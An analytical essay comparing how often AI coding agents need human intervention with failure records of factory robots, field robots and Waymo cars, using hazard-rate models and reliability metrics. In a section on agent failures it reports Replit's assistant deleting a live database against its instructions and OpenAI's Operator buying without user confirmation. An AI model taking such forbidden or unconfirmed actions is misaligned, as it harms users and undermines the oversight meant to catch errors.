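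That increase is a doubling about every four months, close to the growth rate of METR's horizons. The match is probably a coincidence. If better models had caused the increase, turn lengths should have jumped with each new release, but they rose smoothly. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious work, while the product itself improved. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work. A forecast that extended the autumn trend would have been wrong within weeks, even though the models had not become worse.

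Anthropic also counted human interventions in its own employees' sessions. The average fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, a drop of 39% in four months. Shorter sessions could produce the same drop. But the agent's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which makes it more likely that people stepped in less because they needed to less. (Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and which ones succeeded.)

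Claude Code users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Users who let the agent run have to watch it and step in, while those who approve every action can stop a mistake before it happens and have little reason to interrupt.

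An approval is an intervention because the work can't continue without it. A user who turns on automatic approval can therefore remove dozens of interventions from a session without any improvement in the agent.

People also supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, and approving them all takes too long. Claude classified these actions too, and it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares are probably lower.

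### Why the agent stops

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions by cause. The table gives the most common causes.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
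| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The person changed the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops resemble stops in the factories Jones studied. An agent without a password is much like a robot with an empty feeder, and a change of requirements is like the change of car model that a worker had to enter on line B5. At least 19% of the interruptions happened when nothing was wrong with the agent's work. Corrections fall in the largest group, but that group also includes interruptions in which the person added facts they had forgotten to mention.

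Unlike the industrial robots, the agent often stops to ask a person a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of when it is likely to be wrong, but acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments.

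To compare agents with robots, one would like to know how long an agent runs between interventions. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate if turn lengths follow a log-normal curve, as Jones's stoppages roughly did. In such a curve the 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale, so

σ = ln(45 minutes / 45 seconds) / 3.09 = 1.32

mean turn = 45 seconds × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 108 seconds

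If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, they interrupt once every 20 minutes of running time. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and it excludes approvals and the agent's own questions. Jones's figure for a single robot and the equipment around it was 11.5 hours. The coding agents of early 2026 thus needed a person about 35 times as often as a factory robot of 1983. However, the robot repeated the same few welds all day, while the agent received a new task every few minutes.

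### Research tasks at OpenAI

The published figures that come closest to measuring work without correction are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and to sort those tasks by how long a human would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention.

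A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), has newer results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The success rate differed by 11 points between the two bands of task length.

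With two bands, it is possible to estimate a horizon by the same formula that METR uses. Rearranged, the formula is

(t/h)^β = 1/P − 1

If tasks in the two bands typically take 3 and 6 hours, October's success rates give a β of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours, while March's give a β of 1.0 and a horizon of 54 minutes. This is an original calculation, and it can't test whether the curve fits because each month has only two points, the minimum needed to fix it. But it suggests that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete alone half the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. The horizons themselves are very different, because 2.4 hours is about a seventeenth of a working week.

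The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He finds that horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data imply for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's imply. He estimates OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes and argues that it grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the METR chart predict. Naam converted the METR-based horizons from ECI, a general index of AI capability, rather than using direct measurements by METR, so part of the 33-fold gap may come from the conversion. Still, an agent that fails to complete 65% of tasks of four to eight hours unaided is far from having a week-long horizon on those tasks.

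OpenAI's figures can be biased in either direction because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate only tasks they expect the agent to manage, the success rate overstates how well the agent would do on research work in general. As agents improve, researchers also delegate harder tasks, so the rise in the success rate understates the improvement. Some of the tasks may also be impossible for anyone, because an experiment can rest on a bad idea.

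People outside the company now delegate long tasks too. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports on a sample of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. About 81% had made at least one request that would take an experienced human more than half an hour, and 26% had made at least one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, and the figures give little indication of how the tasks turned out.

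### Why the two kinds of record disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, while the Claude Code figures measure how long the agent runs. Anthropic contrasts METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, with a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes for turns in Claude Code. It concludes that models could handle more independence than people give them, though it warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If the agent worked at five times human speed, a 42-minute turn would contain three and a half hours of human work, not far below the horizon. In that case, the most ambitious users would already have been giving the agent tasks near the length at which it fails half the time.

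Running time is also a poor measure of progress because it depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic sells a mode of Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times faster. If writing takes up most of a 45-minute turn, the same work would take about 18 minutes in that mode, and the agent would look less independent in the statistics. Splitting work among several copies of an agent also shortens its turns.

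A second cause is that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. They are self-contained and have a clear criterion for success, and the human experts start with as little background as the agent does. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. A researcher at OpenAI who delegates a job leaves out much of the background that a colleague would know. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. According to the summary that gives GPT-2's horizon, human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems. They did so because the changes were of poor quality or ignored the project's conventions.

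This weakens the case for leaving agents alone more often. If more than half of OpenAI's successful long tasks still needed an intervention in October, then agents succeeded at over 70% of long tasks with human help, compared with 35% without it. The earlier ratio may no longer hold, but if it is still close, users benefit from checking on the agent. Short turns may then reflect sensible supervision as much as excessive caution.

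Field records also depend on how much attention people can give each machine. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour, because many researchers had several agents working at once. Jones's Factory A needed up to nine people for its twelve welding robots, or as few as 1.3 robots per person. Someone with three agents can't watch each one all the time, so each will run longer between interventions even if its work hasn't improved, and some of its mistakes will go unnoticed for longer.

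The share of tasks that agents complete without intervention is the most useful of these measures for a comparison with robots. Unlike running time, it doesn't reward slow work, and it comes from real jobs. Its main weakness is that it relies on an AI classifier to judge whether the work was good, whereas on a robot line a sensor or an inspector could usually check the weld.

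## Do AI agents fail in the way machines do?

AI agents fail only partly in the way machines do. A constant hazard rate, the simplest model in reliability engineering, fits agents' test results about as well as more elaborate curves do. But curves that agree at 50% success differ widely at 99%, and running an agent unsupervised requires a success rate closer to 99%. Agents also fail for different reasons than robots do, and copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks.

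### A half-life for agents

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have a constant hazard if one counts the hours a human expert would need for the task. An agent then has a half-life h, which is the same thing as its 50% time horizon, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

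Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and the agent has to get all of them right because it is bad at recovering from mistakes. This would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work is less likely to complete two. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

Ord compared the half-life curve, which assumes a constant hazard, with Kwa and colleagues' published results for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's own curve and others worse, using one adjustable number per agent while METR's curve uses two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and the difference from the prediction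 is within the margin of error. Ord called his evidence suggestive because he had not done a formal statistical test.

Humans in the same data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so they should have completed 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives the predicted figure as 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his own rule.) Perhaps people are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that averaging over people with different abilities would make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

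### Why the hazard seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull model, which Toyota had used for its robots, to METR's results. Every AI model had a shape parameter k below 1, which means the hazard falls over time. k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Stronger AI models had a lower hazard overall, but k did not change systematically with capability.

This convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard rate, mainly because the result was the same for every model. The human value, k = 0.37, also explains the results on long tasks that had puzzled him. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, it gives a 22% chance of completing a twelve-hour task, compared with 9% for k = 0.6.

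If the hazard really falls during a task, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. But Hamilton warned that longer tasks in METR's data also tend to be harder, and nobody can fully separate the effects of length and difficulty. A falling hazard can appear in the data even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

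Suppose an agent is given equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Its half-life is 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, and the hazard is constant within each task.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Prediction from the one-hour average, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
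| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |

The average success rate falls more and more slowly, because at eight hours the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks and only the easy ones can still lower it. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard falls as the agent works. The early drop in the bathtub curve can arise the same way, when defective machines fail and leave the sound ones running.

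Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that if the averages follow METR's log-logistic curve with slope β, any value of k from β upwards is possible within the tasks, given a suitable mix of difficulties. With β = 0.8, a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a steeply rising one (k = 2) can all produce exactly the same curve. Hamilton's values of k are therefore only lower limits on k within a task, and measuring the same curve more precisely would not change that.

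### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task can help. In the example above, the agent succeeds at 92% of easy two-hour tasks and 25% of hard ones. If it does each task twice, both runs succeed 45% of the time. This matches its success rate on four-hour tasks because, with a constant hazard, two two-hour runs carry the same risk as one four-hour run.

Now suppose that all two-hour tasks were equally hard, with a 58% chance of success on each. Both runs would then succeed only 34% of the time. In the example, single runs don't fall to 34% until tasks are about nine hours long, so two runs would be as risky as one run of four and a half times the length. That could only happen if the later hours of a task were safer than the early ones. Zhao's general rule is

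chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds

A multiple of 2 means the hazard is constant, a larger multiple means it is falling, and a smaller one means it is rising. This rule assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulties.

Real agents' repeated runs agree far more often than they would if all tasks were equally hard. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected under independence. The same pattern appears in an older test of customer-service tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have solved only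 2% on all eight.

When Zhao applied the rule to METR's public data, the evidence for a falling hazard disappeared, and the estimates for many of the best models suggested a rising one. In the main analysis, the 95% interval lay entirely on the rising side for all five of the best models in METR's older data and for nine of ten in the newer data. When the analysis included only tasks that people had timed, this was true of three of the five and none of the ten. Runs launched together may also share a fault, such as a server problem, which would make a constant hazard look like a rising one. The direction of the hazard in METR's data is therefore still uncertain.

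### Do long tasks make their own first steps harder?

Even with repeated runs, reading k as a change during a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. A similar assumption is obvious for a robot, because its chance of failing before noon doesn't depend on whether the shift ends at noon or at midnight.

Zhao tested the assumption for language models by checking their work partway through a chain of simple arithmetic. Each number depended on the one before, and the prompt listed the multipliers and additions. A 24-step chain was exactly the first half of a 48-step chain, so any difference on the first 24 steps had to come from the rest of the task. Each experiment used 100 new chains and ran each one eight times at each length.

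In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. In two more experiments on the same model, the gap ranged from 9.5 to 14 points. In the fourth, which used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

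To find the cause, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the answers. The longer lists accounted for the largest part of the effect on both models, and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than usually cause models trouble.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th number, the model made errors about as rarely as on a short chain. Splitting a long job into pieces may therefore help an agent, as long as somebody can check the result of each piece before passing it on.

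These results come from two fairly small models solving arithmetic problems, and agents' software tasks may behave differently. But if early steps are harder when a task is longer, success rates at different task lengths can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, no matter how many times each task is run.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that agents become less accurate as a run goes on. Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft, recorded 10,664 runs of nine models on four kinds of artificial task. In one kind, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Across all the longer runs, accuracy per step averaged 58% in the first third of the run and 44% in the last third.

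That drop is weak evidence of a rising hazard. A hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet failed, whereas Mittal's average includes runs that already contained an error. Mittal reports that the first error usually came about a third of the way through and that agents rarely recovered from it, so accuracy would be lower in the last third even if the chance of a first error never changed. A constant risk per step was the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

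Mittal's forecast for longer tasks has a related problem. It starts from an average reliability of 61% per step and predicts 42% success for eight steps and 24% for a hundred. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The forecast probably averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, so the easy combinations raise it, as the easy tasks raise the results in the table above. The models are also old, among them GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and each success rate for the hidden chain seems to come from only 15 trials.

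Zhao found that more text in the prompt caused errors, while Mittal found that agents did worse when the system shortened the record of their earlier steps. These findings can both be true because Zhao's extra list entries were useless for the first half of the chain, while the record in Mittal's study contained the agent's own work.

### From 50% to 99%

The choice of curve matters most to someone who wants high reliability. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about what METR's latest tests show. With a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is

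40 hours × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 35 minutes

With METR's log-logistic curve and a slope of 0.6, it is

40 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.6) = 1.1 minutes

The table shows how long the 99% horizon would take to reach 40 hours if every horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the latest pace that Kinniment and colleagues report, and the slope stayed the same.

| Curve | 99% horizon now | Doublings needed | Months to 40 hours at 99% | Months for the next nine |
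|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 | 12 |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 24 minutes | 6.6 | 24 | 12 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 minutes | 10.2 | 37 | 20 |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 1 minute | 11.0 | 40 | 20 |

The wait is 22 months with the most favourable curve and 40 with the least, although all four curves pass through the same point at 50%. Errors in the horizon matter much less. Even the 2.3-fold error ErnestScribbler considered would change the wait by only about four months.

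The slope of 0.6 is close to the one implied by METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, which are 12 hours and a little over one hour. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a few failures on easy tasks can change such a slope substantially. It recalculates the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though the results are strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubles, because the failures had been flattening the whole curve. By the same formula, the implied 99% horizon rises from about 20 seconds to about 4 minutes.

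Some of those failures may come from tasks that are harder than their listed times suggest. According to METR, there is an 80% chance that one person's time on a task is within a factor of three of the true value, and that a researcher's guess is within a factor of four. If a task listed at 15 minutes really takes an hour, a failure on it is wrongly counted as a failure on easy work. Errors in the listed times also flatten the curve, so the true wait for 99% may be shorter than 40 months.

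Existing data can't settle which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted seven AI models better and METR's curve fitted the other seven better. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. The table doesn't show a shorter horizon for the Weibull curve because it uses 0.6 for both curves, whereas METR's curve usually comes out steeper when both are fitted to the same data. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

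All four curves also assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, which may be wrong. METR tried a version with a ceiling of 99.5%, inspired by research on human reliability that found people fail at one trivial task in 100 or 200. If an agent fails 2% of even the shortest tasks, it has no 99% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes.

To show with 95% confidence that an agent has a 99% horizon of 40 hours, a tester would need it to complete about 300 different 40-hour tasks without a single failure. Checking the length of each task by having an expert do it once would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of work for one person.

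### Different causes of failure

A robot's gears wear down with use, but a model's files do not change. If an agent deteriorates during a long task, starting a new run restores it. Most agent failures are errors of judgment, such as misreading an instruction or choosing the wrong approach, so a technician cannot prevent them by replacing parts in advance. An agent's failure rate also depends much more on the task than a robot's does. A welding robot works on nearly identical cars all day, while an agent's success rate can change as soon as its user asks for something else.

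Robots of the same type usually break down at different times. Even when they share a fault, such as one from a bad batch of gears, the breakdowns tend to be spread over weeks or months. Copies of an AI model are identical, and the high agreement between repeated runs suggests that they often fail on the same tasks. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each have an independent 1% chance of failing, it can expect about ten failures and will almost never see more than 20. If the failures have a common cause, the company might see none for months and then hundreds on the day a supplier changes the format of its invoices.

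Shared errors also make one copy of an agent less useful for checking another. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and a second copy reviews its work. If the reviewer independently misses 10% of the mistakes, 1% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind 80% of the mistakes, at least 8% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. A reviewer built on a different model might do better if the two models have different weaknesses.

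Unlike most of the robot lines Jones studied, agents can also carry on after a mistake, and the result may look finished. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of mistakes by agents that had not stopped working. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bought something without the user's confirmation.

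The availability formula shows what late discovery costs. An agent that makes one serious mistake every 40 hours, which someone notices immediately and fixes in an hour, does useful work 98% of the time. If nobody notices for 20 hours and all the work since the mistake has to be redone, the figure is

40 / (40 + 20 + 1) = 66%

The agent is no more error-prone than before. Checking its work more often would recover most of the loss, but each check is an intervention.

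Repairing an agent also differs from repairing a robot. Replacing a robot's broken motor removes the fault, but restarting an agent only clears the errors from that run. The weakness in the model remains, so the next attempt at the same task may well fail in the same way. Users can work around the weakness with better instructions or tools, but the model itself changes only when its developer releases a new version.

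A new AI model release can improve every copy within days, whereas a factory may keep a robot for 10 or 15 years. The release can also introduce new faults, which makes a customer's failure records for the old model less useful. In Hamilton's fits, successive models had lower hazards at every task length without a clear change in k, which gives some reason to expect continuity between models. Better models have therefore not yet narrowed the gap between 50% and 99% horizons, and if that continues, the two will grow at about the same rate.

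### Measuring reliability apart from success

An average success rate leaves out a lot, so researchers have begun to measure reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve reliability measures in four groups.

The measures of consistency compare repeated runs of the same task. One of them takes the agent's success rate p on each task and averages

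(2p − 1)²

Two agents with the same 50% success rate can differ in consistency. An agent that solves every task half the time scores 0, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 1. The second agent is more useful because its user can learn which tasks to give it. Other consistency measures compare the actions the agent took and the time and money it used.

Robustness is the share of an agent's original success rate that remains after researchers reword the instructions, rearrange the data or make a tool fail. Predictability depends largely on whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which would let its user decide which work to check. Safety is measured by how often an agent breaks a rule, such as one against destructive actions, and how serious the violation is.

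Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into an overall score but leave safety out, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Models from all the leading developers scored about the same. The researchers say consistency and predictability need the most work.

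Agents could be failing much less often than they did two years earlier even though their consistency has improved slowly. A model that fails every task gets a perfect score on the consistency formula above. If it improves until it solves each task half the time, its score falls to zero, and only further improvement raises it again. Part of the slow progress may therefore come from models passing through this middle range. But the result suggests that the remaining failures are still hard to predict.

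Khanal and colleagues studied how reliability changes with the length of a task. They tested ten open models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks, which would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Agents received partial credit for the subtasks they finished. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A half-life in human hours would be a reasonable summary of the software results, but it makes little sense for document processing.

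The models' ranking also changed with task length, so a buyer who chose an agent by its results on medium-length tasks could pick the wrong one for long tasks. Khanal and colleagues found that success rates varied more among long tasks than among short ones, especially for the strongest models. They treat this as a sign of capability, because a weak model fails nearly all long tasks and its results therefore hardly vary.

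They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector calculates the entropy of the agent's last few tool calls,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. It reports a meltdown when H is high and has risen suddenly. The strongest models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to their more ambitious plans. However, an agent that calls the same tool again and again has an entropy of zero, so the detector would miss one of the commonest ways of getting stuck. It could also mistake a burst of varied but sensible work for a meltdown.

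Khanal and colleagues then gave the agents a memory of earlier events in the run. This did not improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and it lowered some.

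## Are robots in open environments a closer comparison?

Self-driving cars resemble AI agents more closely than factory arms do, because cars and agents both meet situations that nobody prepared them for, while a welding arm repeats one motion inside a fence. By some measures, the distance self-driving cars travel between interventions has doubled every one to two years. That is faster than the doubling time of about six years for factory arms, but much slower than the few months for software agents. Rescue robots and robots that run on learned models also meet unfamiliar situations, but their published records are too sparse to show a trend.

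### Ground robots in rubble and on army ranges

The best-known failure records for mobile robots come from the University of South Florida. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered thirteen robots of seven models over two years. The mean time between failures was 8 hours, and the robots were available less than 50% of the time, so the average repair must have taken more than 8 hours.

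*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of ground robots for search and rescue or military use. One study followed the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another covered regular use of thirteen robots over two years, and the other eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood. Mean times between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours. One study recorded 35 failures in 32 days.

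By comparison, robots in the British factories that Jones studied ran for 347 hours between failures in 1983, 17 to 58 times as long as the field robots. But deciding what to do was only part of the field robots' problem. People steered many of them over a video link, and unfamiliar ground was still hard on the hardware. Common causes of failure included weak radio links, too little bandwidth for the video, unstable control systems and machines designed for a narrow range of conditions. In one study, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings. In another, 54% were in the control system.

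These figures don't give a doubling time, because they all describe robots from around 2000. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) notes that the range of 6 to 20 hours depends on what counts as a failure, so a rise from 6 to 20 could be a change of definition. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) gives the same range and draws on overlapping data.

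### Miles between disengagements

Self-driving cars have a longer record because California has required one since 2014. Companies that test there must report every disengagement, which is when the test driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. A disengagement would be called an intervention for a factory robot, and usually nothing is broken.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has the most useful series of disengagement rates. Automotive Fleet gives Waymo's 2015 rate as 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and The Robot Report gives figures for 2016 and 2017. Later figures come from Waymo (2019), Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and *New CA DMV Numbers* by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

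| Year of testing | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | Automotive Fleet |
| 2016 | 5,128 | The Robot Report |
| 2017 | 5,596 | The Robot Report |
| 2018 | 11,017 | Waymo |
| 2020 | 29,945 | Crowe |
| 2025 | 19,234 | Consumer Watchdog |

The distance Waymo's test cars drove between disengagements grew 24-fold from 2015 to 2020, doubling every 13 months. Without the fourfold jump in the first year, the doubling time is 19 months. From 2015 to 2025 it is two and a half years, because the distance was shorter in 2025 than in 2020. If the distance had kept doubling every 13 months, it would have exceeded 700,000 miles in 2025.

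Chance could explain some of the decline. Waymo reported only 21 disengagements in 2020, so the 95% confidence interval for the average distance between them runs from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. But chance could hardly explain the lack of growth. A more likely reason is that the tests changed. Hawkins, in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*, reports that Waymo's rate had already worsened in 2021 and that the company attributed this to a new vehicle. Cars that could drive without a test driver also moved into Waymo's passenger service, which the reports don't cover.

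According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies do not have to report disengagements for operations under a deployment permit. Waymo's test cars drove 3.3 million miles in the 2025 reporting year. By February 2026, its driverless cars were driving more than that every week, so the official disengagement data now cover only a small and probably unusual part of Waymo's driving.

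The department also says the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a messy statistic because teams report different things. Even one company's figures can be hard to compare across years. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, with more than a hundred disengagements each year, but its software is unlikely to have become three times worse. Cruise came close to Waymo in 2020, with 28,520 miles per disengagement, but General Motors closed its robotaxi business four years later.

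California proposes to replace disengagements with measures such as hard braking, traffic violations, system failures and cars that get stuck. These should measure safety better, but the change would end the only long series of data on interventions.

### What driverless cars still need people for

A robotaxi without a test driver can still get remote assistance from staff who respond to its requests and suggest what to do, while the car keeps control of the driving. In 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports that all seven refused to say. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that the frequency of help for the company's driverless trucks "varies". Waymo, in the same set of letters, claimed that requests per mile had fallen materially but gave no rate.

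California's utilities regulator publishes a better figure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is one every 206 miles, or about 4 per 100 rides. Waymo's driverless cars stopped for remote help roughly 93 times as often per mile as its test drivers had taken over in 2025. The two events are different, but a forecast of the need for people based on disengagements alone would have been far too low, as would a forecast for Jones's lines that counted only broken robots.

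Assuming an average speed of 15 to 20 miles an hour, a robotaxi takes 10 to 14 hours to drive 206 miles. A 1983 factory robot and the equipment around it ran for a similar time, 11.5 hours, between incidents, but the robotaxi drives in city traffic and takes a new route every trip.

The labour involved is much smaller than in Jones's factories, though. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Jones's Factory A needed up to nine people for twelve robots. An agent can help one car and then another without walking anywhere, each exchange usually takes seconds, and a stopped taxi doesn't idle the rest of the fleet. (The 70 don't include the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.)

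Hubbard's data are not enough to estimate a useful doubling time. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Had it been halving every 13 months, it would have dropped to about 4.2. One flat quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially since Waymo had suspended freeway driving for part of both quarters and drove many more of its miles empty. Collisions per mile, counting even trivial contact, fell by about 40% in the same quarter, so a fleet can evidently become safer without needing less help.

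Intervention counts here also depend on how an intervention is defined. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so requests must far outnumber answers. An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo remote operator who said he intervened around 30 times a day, while the company reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. His figure may include remote help or cars outside California.

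Remote staff can also introduce errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Construction zones

Waymo's recent trouble on freeways shows that robots with a good overall record can still fail in unfamiliar situations. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over 270 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three of them had entered an active construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around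 police cars that were slowing traffic.

Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May. Waymo made changes and began returning to freeways in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Road closures are common, but the arrangement of cones, signs and workers varies, so a fix for the arrangements seen in May may not cover those seen in November. Three cars also made the same mistake at one closure, which one would expect from copies of the same software but not from gearboxes, which wear out separately.

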